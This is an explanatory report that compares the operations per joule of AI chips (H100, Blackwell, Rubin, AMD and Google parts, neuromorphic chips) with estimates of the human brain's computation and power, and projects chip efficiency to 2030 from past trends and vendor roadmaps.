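# Operations per joule: computer chips projected to 2030 compared with estimates of the human brain

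## What does it mean to compare a chip with a brain?

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while a single AI processor can draw hundreds. Engineers and neuroscientists often compare the two by energy efficiency, meaning the number of elementary computing operations each performs per joule of energy. Chips keep improving on this measure, which raises the question of whether the chips of around 2030 will perform as many operations per joule as the brain does.

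Projecting a chip's operations per joule is a question about engineering trends. The brain is harder to assess because nobody can directly count its operations. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second a plausible amount for matching it. He wrote the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Because his range spans a factor of ten thousand, it helps to be clear first about what is being counted.

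### Operations, watts and joules

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, with significant digits and an exponent. The plural is FLOPs, and FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second.

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of using it, one joule per second. Divide a chip's FLOP/s by its power in watts and the seconds cancel:

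(FLOP/s) ÷ (J/s) = FLOP/J

The "FLOP/s per watt" that manufacturers advertise is the same as FLOPs per joule. Carlsmith puts the V100, a graphics processor that Nvidia launched in 2017, at about 10^14 FLOP/s and 300 watts. That is 3.3 × 10^11 FLOP/J, or 3 picojoules (3 × 10^-12 joules) per operation. The arithmetic itself takes far less energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, some 64,000 times as much. Chips spend less energy on fetching by reusing each fetched number many times.

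The amount of work in a FLOP also depends on the precision of the numbers involved, which is the fixed number of bits (binary digits) used to store each one. AI chips commonly offer 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats, called FP16, FP8 and FP4. Sixteen bits can form 65,536 different patterns, eight can form 256 and four can form only 16. The number 2.7, for example, is stored as about 2.699 in FP16, as 2.75 in the more precise of the two common FP8 formats, and as 3 in FP4, which has no values between 2 and 3.

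Arithmetic takes less energy at lower precision. Carlsmith cites a count by Hänninen and colleagues, in which the most efficient current digital circuits for multiplying two n-bit numbers erase 8n² bits. That is 512 bits for an 8-bit multiplication and 128 for a 4-bit one, so halving the precision cuts the number of erased bits to a quarter. Many neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding, so chipmakers have moved towards shorter formats. The same chip can therefore have several FLOP/J ratings, with the highest for the least precise numbers. A claim that a chip has matched the brain means little unless it states the precision.

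### The brain's figures

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. A typical neuron receives signals on branching extensions called dendrites and sends them along a single fibre called the axon. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down the axon to its many endings. Each ending meets another cell at a junction called a synapse. There, a spike can release chemicals that cross the narrow gap and push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. Modellers summarise the size of that push as the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, and these changes are among the main ways the brain learns. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, and most published estimates of the brain's computation start by counting these events.

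The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, showed that such a small sample leaves the average uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion. A later study applied the same technique to the brains of five elderly women and got an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a clear explanation for the gap, but it hardly matters for the energy comparison because the number of synapses is far less certain. Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, uses about 8,000 synapses per neuron, or 7 × 10^14 for 86 billion neurons.

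The brain's 20-watt figure is better established. The brain takes about 20% of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), and the body uses around 100 watts, which gives a rough estimate of 20 watts. To get a better estimate, physiologists have to measure how much fuel the brain uses. Brain cells use glucose and oxygen to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), the molecule that powers most of what a cell does.

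Kety and Schmidt (1948), in *The Nitrous Oxide Method for the Quantitative Determination of Cerebral Blood Flow*, measured how much oxygen the brain consumes. Fourteen healthy young men breathed a mixture containing 15% nitrous oxide for ten minutes while the experimenters drew blood from an artery and from the internal jugular vein, which drains the brain. The brain absorbs nitrous oxide without consuming it, so they could calculate blood flow from how quickly the level in the vein approached the level in the artery. The flow averaged 54 cubic centimetres per minute for every 100 grams of brain. Multiplying flow by the difference in oxygen between the two vessels gave an average consumption of 3.3 cubic centimetres of oxygen per minute for every 100 grams.

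Kety and Schmidt's result implies that a 1.4-kilogram brain uses 46 cubic centimetres of oxygen a minute, close to the 49 in a more recent review, *Synapses*. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules for each cubic centimetre of oxygen, so 46 cubic centimetres a minute corresponds to 16 watts.

Estimating the brain's power from its glucose consumption gives a higher figure. *Brain Energetics, Mitochondria, and Traumatic Brain Injury* (2019) puts that consumption at 5.6 milligrams per 100 grams per minute, and a 1.4-kilogram brain that burned all of it would release 20 watts. This figure is higher partly because the brain does not burn all the glucose it takes up. Complete combustion uses six molecules of oxygen for each molecule of glucose, but the brain-scanning study *Nonoxidative glucose consumption during focal physiologic neural activity* found a ratio of 4.1 in people at rest.

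Counting only the energy that reaches the cells' machinery gives a much lower figure. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates that a mole of glucose yields 1,235 kilojoules as ATP, compared with 2,801 if burned, and arrives at 9.6 watts for the whole brain. The range of 10 to 20 watts that Carlsmith found in the literature therefore partly reflects a choice about which energy to count. Levy and Calvert's narrower count, in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, attributes just 0.1 watts of ATP to computation in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication.

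The brain's full 20 watts is the fairest figure to use in a comparison with chips, because a chip's rated power also covers everything it turns into heat, including the power used to move data and the power used while idle. Using 10 watts instead would double the brain's operations per joule, but a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty about how many operations to credit the brain with.

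### From a brain estimate to operations per joule

Let C be an estimate of the brain's computation, in operations per second. The brain runs on 20 watts, so by this estimate it performs C/20 operations per joule. A chip that performs E operations per joule needs C/E watts to supply C. On this estimate, the chip reaches parity with the brain when E equals C/20, because it can then supply C on 20 watts.

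If C is 10^15 operations per second, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. A V100 performs 3.3 × 10^11, which makes it 150 times less efficient, and matching the brain would take 3,000 watts, or in practice ten V100s. With the same chips, the power needed would be 30 watts if C were 10^13, close to the brain's 20 watts, and 300 kilowatts if C were 10^17.

In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) did this division with C as the rate of synaptic events and got between 3.5 and 35 trillion operations per joule for the brain. Most of the 170 AI accelerators in the survey that Olin-Ammentorp used fell below 3.5 trillion. Some came near or passed that figure, particularly those that work on 4-bit and 8-bit integers. Their low precision complicates the comparison, because it is not obvious whether a 4-bit multiplication does more work than a synaptic event, less, or the same amount.

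### What "equivalent to the brain" can mean

A V100's rating of 10^14 FLOP/s follows from how many arithmetic units it has and how fast they run. The brain has no such rating because it has no arithmetic units or clock, and whatever it does with voltages and chemicals need not break down into additions and multiplications. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a FLOP/s figure for the brain but warns against taking the analogy with digital computers literally. Researchers can estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what the brain does, but the answer depends on what the computer is required to do.

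Carlsmith explains the difficulty with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks, and the only example you can study is an old bridge nearby. If the old bridge is brick, you can count its bricks. If it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the job of a given amount of steel, and you may end up confident that 100,000 are enough. You still won't know the minimum, because a better design might need far fewer. If someone asks how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, there is no answer until they say what they want to know.

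An estimate of how much computation is enough to perform the brain's tasks can show that a chip is efficient enough, but not that it is too inefficient. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, a chip that reaches 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J can supply the arithmetic on 20 watts, given sufficient memory and the right software, which may be very hard to write. A chip that falls short of that efficiency might still be good enough, because a better algorithm might do the same tasks with a hundredth of the operations.

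Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of "equivalent to the brain" into four groups. The simplest is based only on task performance. It is the fewest FLOP/s that could do the brain's tasks by any method. This minimum is very hard to estimate because it depends on how efficient algorithms can become, and an existing brain is only indirect evidence about that. But Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. In that case, the computation the brain uses would be close to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

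One can add the condition that the machine must do the tasks in something like the brain's way. This makes neuroscience more directly relevant, but it is unclear how close the likeness must be. Simulating every molecule is surely too much, while a program that copied only the division of labour between the two hemispheres, and did everything inside them by some hyper-efficient method, seems to do too little. Carlsmith found no principled place to draw the line in between. The same problem arises with machines that engineers understand completely. The MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, can run the game Donkey Kong. An engineer reproducing "the way the chip does it" could copy the individual transistors, the logic gates, or only the larger circuits, and would get a different count of operations each time.

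Another condition, findability, limits the comparison to systems that some particular process could produce. Carlsmith's favourite version is the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to perform the brain's tasks will use. This is the most useful quantity for a forecaster, but it also depends on what training methods and data people will have, which can't be determined by counting synapses.

The remaining group relies on analogies with computers. One definition counts the operations the brain performs each second, but the result depends on what the analyst treats as a basic operation. The brain opens and closes ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane, far more often than it passes spikes through synapses, and an estimate based on either needs a reason for the choice. Carlsmith writes, "You can't just pick a thing to count, and count it." A more promising definition is the number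 of FLOP/s that would be enough for any useful task that a perfectly skilled programmer could get the brain to do. Christiano proposed testing a definition by applying it to a machine whose rating is already known. This one gives a V100 chip its rated 10^14 FLOP/s, whereas the FLOP/s needed to simulate the chip transistor by transistor would be far higher. However, the definition doesn't specify what the programmer may do to the brain. Teaching a person is clearly allowed, but rewiring the brain into a different device is not, and nobody has worked out where the limit falls between the two.

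Published values of C are not all answers to the same question. Mechanistic estimates count the computation needed to model the brain's own signalling, and rely on brain-likeness. Functional estimates start from artificial systems that already perform some of the brain's tasks, so they bear more on findability. Two estimates can therefore differ by a factor of a thousand without either being wrong.

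## How many operations per joule do AI chips deliver in 2026?

The H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia launched in 2022, can perform about 10^15 FP16 FLOP/s at 700 watts. That is 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, four times the efficiency of the V100. The research group Epoch AI lists the same value. In its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), only Meta's in-house MTIA chip was more efficient, at 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

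The table below repeats the division for more recent chips. Nvidia gives throughputs for the H100, for two versions of its Blackwell GPU (Nvidia, 2026), and for Rubin, Blackwell's successor, which went into full production in 2026. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, gives them for the MI355X of 2025 and the MI455X, launched in July 2026. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives them for the current pair of tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs: the 8t for training models and the 8i for running them.

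Some of the power ratings are less certain. Nvidia's Rubin specifications give no wattage for a single GPU, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts it at 2,300 watts, up from 1,800 in earlier plans. AMD gives no wattage for the MI455X. The only figure here is AlgeriaTech's second-hand "over 2kW", so the efficiencies in that row are upper limits. Google publishes no wattage for its TPUs and says only that both deliver up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation.

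| Chip | Dense petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) at FP16 / FP8 / FP4 | Rated power (watts) | 10^12 FLOP/J at FP16 / FP8 / FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 / 1.98 / – | 700 | 1.4 / 2.8 / – |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200) | 2.25 / 4.5 / 9 | 1,000 | 2.3 / 4.5 / 9.0 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 2.5 / 5 / 10 | 1,200 | 2.1 / 4.2 / 8.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 / 17.5 / 35 | 2,300 (reported) | 1.7 / 7.6 / 15 |
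| AMD MI355X | 2.5 / 5 / 10.1 | 1,400 | 1.8 / 3.6 / 7.2 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 / 20.1 / 40.3 | over 2,000 (reported) | under 2.5 / under 10 / under 20 |
| Google TPU 8t | – / – / 12.6 | not published | – |
| Google TPU 8i | – / – / 10.1 | not published | – |

Efficiency at FP16 has improved little. The better of the two Blackwell versions is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, and Rubin is less efficient than either Blackwell version. This is well short of the 40% annual improvement in Epoch AI's title. Most of the progress has come at lower precision. Rubin at FP4 delivers more than five times as many operations per joule as the H100 does at FP8, its most efficient precision.

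Nvidia chose to use Rubin's extra transistors and power to favor low-precision arithmetic. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, calculates that Rubin's dense FP4 and FP8 throughput is about 3.5 times the GB200's, but its FP16 throughput is only 1.6 times as high. Its power is 1.9 times as high, so its FP16 efficiency is lower. FP16 efficiency also fell with Blackwell Ultra, an upgraded version of Blackwell. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at 1,080 dense petaFLOP/s in FP4, against 720 for the GB200 rack, but gives the same FP16 figure for both. Power rose to about 1,400 watts per GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, so FP16 efficiency fell from 2.1 × 10^12 to 1.8 × 10^12 operations per joule.

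Efficiency also depends on how fast the chip runs. The GB200 version of Blackwell draws 20% more power than the B200 and delivers 11% more throughput. Faster switching generally requires a higher voltage, and the energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage. Buyers who are short of chips rather than electricity will accept lower efficiency in return for more throughput, so the chips on sale are less efficient than they could be.

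### Skipped zeros

All the throughputs in the table are "dense", meaning they count only the arithmetic the chip performs. Makers often advertise a higher "sparse" figure. In the usual scheme, a developer prunes a neural network until two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip skips the multiplications by zero and finishes in half the time, but the maker still counts the skipped operations.

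Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s) at FP16, with an asterisk. According to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet, the dense figure, without sparsity, is half as large. That works out to 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP/J with sparsity and 1.4 × 10^12 without it. Rubin's advertised 50 petaFLOP/s at FP4 also assumes sparsity, but its dense figure is 35 petaFLOP/s, so halving an advertised figure doesn't always give the dense one.

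Even specialists mix sparse and dense ratings. The comparison table in Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* lists the older MI355X at 10 petaFLOP/s at FP8, which is apparently the sparse rating, since AMD's own dense figure is 5. The same row lists Rubin's dense rating of 17.5 petaFLOP/s.

The dense figure is the right one to compare with the brain. Counts of synaptic events include only the spikes that arrive and leave out synapses that stay silent, so counting the operations a chip skips would apply a more generous rule to the chip.

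### Peak and sustained throughput

A chip's peak throughput is the number of operations its arithmetic units can complete in one clock cycle, multiplied by the number of cycles per second. The chip reaches this peak only if every unit has new numbers to work on in every cycle. In practice, units wait for data from memory, results from other chips, or slower steps that the matrix circuits cannot do.

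At Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design, AMD reported that the MI455X reached a measured 20 petaFLOP/s at FP4, half its rated peak of 40.3 (ServeTheHome, *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). AMD said this was 3.3 times the MI355X's result, which implies that the older chip reached about 6 petaFLOP/s, or 60% of its peak. Peak throughput quadrupled between the two generations, while measured throughput rose 3.3-fold. The MI455X was new when AMD tested it, and better software may bring its measured throughput closer to the peak. But AMD had good reason to pick a favourable test for its own chip, and many real workloads probably reach less than half the peak.

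Halving the throughput does not quite halve the FLOP/J, because a chip draws less than its rated power when its arithmetic units are partly idle. Calculating a sustained figure would require throughput and power measured during the same run, and chip specifications do not include such measurements.

### Chip, rack and data centre

The rated power of a GPU covers the processor and the memory packaged with it. It leaves out the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that feed it work, the network that joins it to other GPUs, the losses in converting the electricity supply, and the cooling. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* puts this additional power at 670 watts per GPU for the GB200, raising the total from 1,200 to 1,870 watts. Including it lowers the operations per joule by 36% at every precision.

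Nvidia says a 100-megawatt Rubin data centre holds 40,000 GPUs and performs 160 exaFLOP/s (1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s) at FP16, which is 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J. At FP4, its efficiency is 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/J. Both are about 8% below the chip-level figures in the table, a much smaller drop than the GB200's.

These figures look too favourable. They allow 2,500 watts per GPU for everything on the site, but *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, by the server maker 2CRSi, puts a rack of 72 GPUs at roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts or more, which is 2,600 to 3,200 watts per GPU before the building's cooling. Power management probably explains the difference. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026) reports that Nvidia can fit 40% more GPUs into the same power supply by adjusting the whole system as it runs. Without that 40%, the site would hold about 28,600 GPUs at 3,500 watts each, which is in line with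 the upper rack figure plus some cooling. If this explanation is right, Nvidia has multiplied the peak throughput of one GPU by more GPUs than the site could run at full power at once. On the more cautious count of 28,600 GPUs, Rubin's FP4 efficiency at the level of the data centre is 1.0 × 10^13 operations per joule.

Neither boundary exactly matches the one used for the brain's 20-watt figure. That figure includes all of the brain's long-distance communication, which for a large AI system happens partly outside the chip. It excludes the heart and lungs, which supply the brain and remove its heat, much as a data centre's equipment does for a GPU.

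### A worked example

The table below shows how much these choices can change the answer for the GB200's Blackwell GPU. Each row changes one thing from the row above it. Nvidia gives no measured throughput for the GB200, so the last row assumes that it sustains half its peak, as AMD's MI455X did.

| What is counted | PetaFLOP/s | Watts | FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, including skipped zeros | 20 | 1,200 | 1.7 × 10^13 |
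| FP4, dense | 10 | 1,200 | 8.3 × 10^12 |
| FP8, dense | 5 | 1,200 | 4.2 × 10^12 |
| FP16, dense | 2.5 | 1,200 | 2.1 × 10^12 |
| FP16, dense, with the GPU's share of the data centre | 2.5 | 1,870 | 1.3 × 10^12 |
| The same, at half of peak | 1.25 | 1,870 | 6.7 × 10^11 |

The first figure is 25 times the last, although both describe the same chip. Precision accounts for a factor of four, skipped zeros for two, the assumed shortfall from peak for two and the power boundary for 1.6. The fourth row, dense FP16 at peak and at the chip's rated power, is the kind of figure Epoch AI uses. It has the advantage of being available for older chips, but it overstates what an operator gets from each joule in a data centre and ignores the low-precision formats that account for most of chipmakers' recent gains.

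### Ten times more tokens per megawatt

On 21 July 2026, Nvidia announced a far larger gain than any in these tables. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, had run the language model DeepSeek-R1 on a Vera Rubin rack and an older Grace Blackwell rack, and the Vera Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a word or part of one. Vera and Grace are the CPUs that accompany the Rubin and Blackwell GPUs.

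Tokens per second per megawatt is a measure of tokens per joule, and it depends on three things:

tokens per joule = (peak FLOP/J × share of the peak achieved) ÷ FLOPs per token

Peak FLOP/J rose much less than tenfold. Based on the chips' rated power, Rubin is 1.8 times as efficient as the GB200 at FP4 and FP8, and slightly less efficient at FP16. The gain at FP4 is 2.6-fold if we count the whole data centre's power and use Nvidia's favourable figure of 2,500 watts per GPU for Rubin. Both racks ran the same model, so the FLOPs per token were presumably about the same. Most of the improvement must then have come from Rubin achieving a share of its peak about four to five times as large as Blackwell's.

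This was possible because GPUs tend to be badly underused when they generate text. To produce each token, a GPU has to fetch many weights from memory, and it may do little arithmetic with each one. DeepSeek-R1 is also a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it consists partly of many specialised sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The sub-networks sit on different GPUs, which adds a further delay while the GPUs wait for one another's results. Rubin's memory delivers 19.2 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for the GB200's, and Nvidia also credits faster links between the GPUs. Neither change raises peak FLOP/J.

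Nvidia's earlier projections for Blackwell show how much the links between GPUs can matter. For a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, Nvidia projected 116 tokens per second per GPU in a GB200 rack, which links 72 GPUs, and 58 in a B200 server, which links eight. The two GPUs differ by only 11% in peak throughput. For the H100, it projected 3.5 tokens per second per GPU, so it expected 33 times the output from the GB200 with about five times the dense throughput.

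Software can change the number just as much. SiliconANGLE reports that CoreWeave raised the Blackwell rack's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months by applying optimisations made for Rubin. The chips' rated FLOP/J stayed the same. Rubin's lead therefore depends partly on the date of the Blackwell software used in the comparison.

It also depends on how fast each user wants an answer. An operator can serve many users at once and use each fetched weight for all of them, which keeps the arithmetic units busy but slows each reply. Faster replies require smaller groups. In a later comparison with Blackwell Ultra, on a different model, Nvidia put Rubin's advantage at 10 times, rising to 30 as replies got faster, according to ServeTheHome. These numbers are relevant to someone who sells tokens and has a limited supply of electricity, but a comparison with C/20 needs operations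 per joule.

### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips copy some features of the brain's design. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and many of them communicate in spikes, so that a circuit works only when a spike reaches it. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists 15 × 10^12 operations per joule for Intel's Loihi 2 and 6.4 × 10^12 for SpiNNaker2, which SpiNNcloud Systems sells. The chips use 2.3 and 0.7 watts respectively, far less than a GPU.

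Both ratings count multiplications and additions of low-precision numbers, comparable to those in a GPU's 8-bit rating, rather than spikes. Katti and colleagues compare them with 5.65 × 10^12 operations per joule for the H100, which is the sparse rating; the dense rating is 2.8 × 10^12. Loihi 2 is rated about five times as efficient as the H100 when the dense rating is used. It is rated only twice as efficient as Rubin at FP8, and Rubin's rating already exceeds SpiNNaker2's.

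TrueNorth, which IBM unveiled in 2014, is rated in synaptic operations. When a spike arrives at one of the chip's artificial synapses, the chip looks up that synapse's weight and adds it to the receiving neuron's running total. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike is either present or absent. TrueNorth performs 4 × 10^11 synaptic operations per joule, or one for every 2.5 picojoules. This figure isn't directly comparable with Loihi 2's higher one, because the two count different kinds of operations.

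A synaptic operation is the closest electronic counterpart to a synaptic event in the brain, and comparing the two doesn't require assuming how many FLOPs a synaptic event is worth. Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain, 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule, is 9 to 90 times TrueNorth's figure. A chip built with newer transistors than TrueNorth's would presumably perform more operations per joule. But a real synapse does more than add a fixed weight to a total, so the comparison may still overstate the chip's efficiency relative to the brain's.

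Other designs do the arithmetic with analogue electronics. IBM's HERMES stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a small memory cell and multiplies by passing a current through it. It reaches 9.8 × 10^12 operations per joule at low precision and 2.5 × 10^12 at high precision, so precision affects efficiency as much here as it does in a GPU. Differences between the memory cells also limit how exact the results can be.

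Katti and colleagues do not expect data centres to install neuromorphic chips alongside GPUs in the near term. Spiking networks are hard to train, the programming tools are immature, and most neuromorphic chips run networks trained on conventional hardware. Small robots and sensors are a better fit, since they have little power to spare and often have nothing to process until something in front of them changes. An earlier Loihi chip has steered an insect-sized drone, handling everything from the camera signal to the flight controls.

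## How many operations per joule might chips deliver around 2030?

Forecasters can extend past trends, read chipmakers' plans, or model how far transistors can still shrink. Extending the efficiency trend in leading AI chips gives the 2030 reference value of 2 × 10^13 FP16 FLOP/J, about 15 times the H100's. This is probably too high for FP16, because chipmakers now put most of their effort into less precise arithmetic, but it looks about right for FP8.

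### Koomey's law

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues reported in 2011 that the number of computations per unit of electricity had doubled every 1.6 years since the beginning of the computer age, or grown 54% a year. This pattern became known as Koomey's law. Koomey later reanalyzed the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that progress had slowed after 2000 to a doubling every 2.6 years, or 31% a year. Newer data from AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched this slower trend almost exactly.

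The slowdown occurred because engineers stopped lowering the voltage each time they shrank the transistor, a practice known as Dennard scaling that lasted until about 2000. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the transistor stores per volt. Shrinking every dimension by 30% cuts the capacitance by about 30%, which reduces the switching energy by the same proportion if the voltage is unchanged. Lowering the voltage by 30% as well brings the total reduction to about two thirds.

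Voltages have almost stopped falling, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak too much current when they are off. But switching energy still drops with each new manufacturing process because capacitance keeps falling, as *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Supercomputers have improved at a similar pace. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that the highest supercomputer efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023, a gain of 35% a year.

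### The trend in AI chips

Epoch AI's estimate of 40% a year is based on only nine widely used AI chips and has a confidence interval of 30% to 60%. It appears in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute. The paper also cites a slower estimate by Hobbhahn and colleagues of 26% a year, based on 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023. The larger set gives a much narrower interval, 23% to 29%, but is less representative of the chips that AI companies buy in bulk.

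EPRI's own forecast uses the average of the two, 33% a year. EPRI also has a faster scenario of 52% a year, which assumes that AI developers double their operations per joule by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training within five years. A projection for FP16 has to leave out that doubling.

Epoch AI's topic page *AI energy use*, which has entries as recent as September 2026, still puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year.

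This may be too high. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the FP16 throughput of AI hardware has grown by 36% a year. Power draw has also risen, from 300 watts for the V100 to 700 for the H100. When power rises, efficiency has to grow more slowly than throughput, so 40% growth in efficiency and 36% growth in throughput can't both describe the same set of chips. The 40% figure is probably due in part to which nine chips are in the sample.

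### Deriving the reference value

The calculation starts from the H100's 1.4 × 10^12 FP16 FLOP/J in 2022 and applies eight years of growth at 40%. Squaring 1.4 gives 1.96 for two years, squaring again gives 3.84 for four, and squaring once more gives 14.8 for eight:

1.4 × 10^12 × 14.8 = 2.07 × 10^13 FLOP/J

Rounded, this is 2 × 10^13 FLOP/J, or 50 femtojoules per operation, compared with about 700 for the H100.

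The starting point affects the projection less than the growth rate does. A projection that starts from Meta's MTIA chip, which delivered 2.1 × 10^12 operations per joule in 2024, gives 1.6 × 10^13 around 2030. The table below uses the H100 as the starting point throughout and varies the growth rate.

| Annual growth | Where the rate comes from | Growth over eight years | FP16 FLOP/J in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
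| 12% | H100 to the best Blackwell version, with no further gain by 2026 | 2.5-fold | 3.5 × 10^12 |
| 26% | 47 GPUs, 2010–2023 | 6.4-fold | 8.9 × 10^12 |
| 30% | Low end of Epoch AI's interval, and close to Koomey's rate since 2000 | 8.2-fold | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| 33% | EPRI's average | 9.8-fold | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| 40% | Nine leading AI chips | 14.8-fold | 2.1 × 10^13 |
| 60% | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 43-fold | 6.0 × 10^13 |

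Halfway through the projection's eight years, chips are behind it. The trend implied 2.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J in 2024, and Blackwell came fairly close with 2.3 × 10^12. By 2026, the trend had reached 5.4 × 10^12, but Rubin delivered only 1.7 × 10^12, less than Blackwell. To reach the reference value from Blackwell's level, chips would have to improve ninefold in the next four years, or more than 70% a year.

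At FP8, however, efficiency rose 2.7-fold in four years, from 2.8 × 10^12 operations per joule on the H100 to 7.6 × 10^12 on Rubin. Another 2.7-fold gain would bring FP8 efficiency to 2 × 10^13 operations per joule in 2030.

### Chipmakers' plans

Nvidia has released a new GPU architecture about every two years. It plans to release Rubin Ultra, an enlarged Rubin, in 2027 and the next architecture, Feynman, in 2028. A new Nvidia chip in 2030 would therefore probably belong to the generation after Feynman, about which little is known.

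In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber, the rack meant to connect 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). The problem was the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the GPUs to one another. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, an article by 龙 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes a board of 78 layers, made by pressing together three boards of 26. Connecting the GPUs with copper cables instead would take more than 20,000 cables.

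Nvidia had also worked on a stopgap of two older racks placed back to back, but dropped it after customers objected, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026).

Li (2026) reports in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* that Nvidia denies the delay. In mid-July the company said again that its roadmap was intact, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin machines. But Shilov (2026) notes in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Huang did not address the Kyber rumours. Tu (2026) reports in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* that suppliers in Taiwan said the problem was unlikely to change Nvidia's plans for the chips themselves.

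Even if SemiAnalysis is right, the delay should have little effect on peak FLOP/J, which doesn't depend on the links between GPUs. SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled a version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies (separate pieces of silicon in one package) and kept one with two. The two-die version has about half the performance, but it also needs roughly half the power because it has half as much silicon. Rubin Ultra belongs to the same generation as Rubin, so either version would probably deliver about as many operations per joule as Rubin.

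Nvidia's efficiency claims don't help much with a projection. Its July 2026 claims for Blackwell are again about tokens rather than FLOPs (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA touts Blackwell's AI efficiency gains in racks*).

In 2025 AMD set a target of making its AI racks 20 times as energy-efficient by 2030 as they were in 2024, which requires a gain of 65% a year. The target covers everything in the rack, including CPUs, memory, networking and fans. AMD's performance score combines sustained FLOP/s with the speed of the memory and of the links between GPUs. AMD also assumes that AI developers will keep moving to lower precision. If the move from FP16 to FP4 made the racks four times as efficient, AMD would need only a fivefold gain from everything else, or 31% a year. The target therefore departs less from past trends than it seems to.

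Mamaluy and colleagues cite a roadmap from an office of the US Department of Energy that aims to improve the energy efficiency of microelectronics 100-fold within a decade and 1,000-fold within two. These targets are equivalent to average gains of 58% and 41% a year, respectively. They are research goals, and no manufacturer has committed to products that would meet them.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips for Nvidia and AMD, gives much smaller numbers. It says its N2 process uses 25 to 30% less power at the same speed than N3, the generation used for Rubin. For A14, which it plans to introduce in 2028, it promises up to 30% less than N2. If chips in 2030 get the full benefit of both steps, the same circuit will need about half the energy, which doubles operations per joule in four years, or 19% a year. But TSMC's percentages apply to logic circuits, and a GPU also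 uses energy for memory and long wires, which benefit less.

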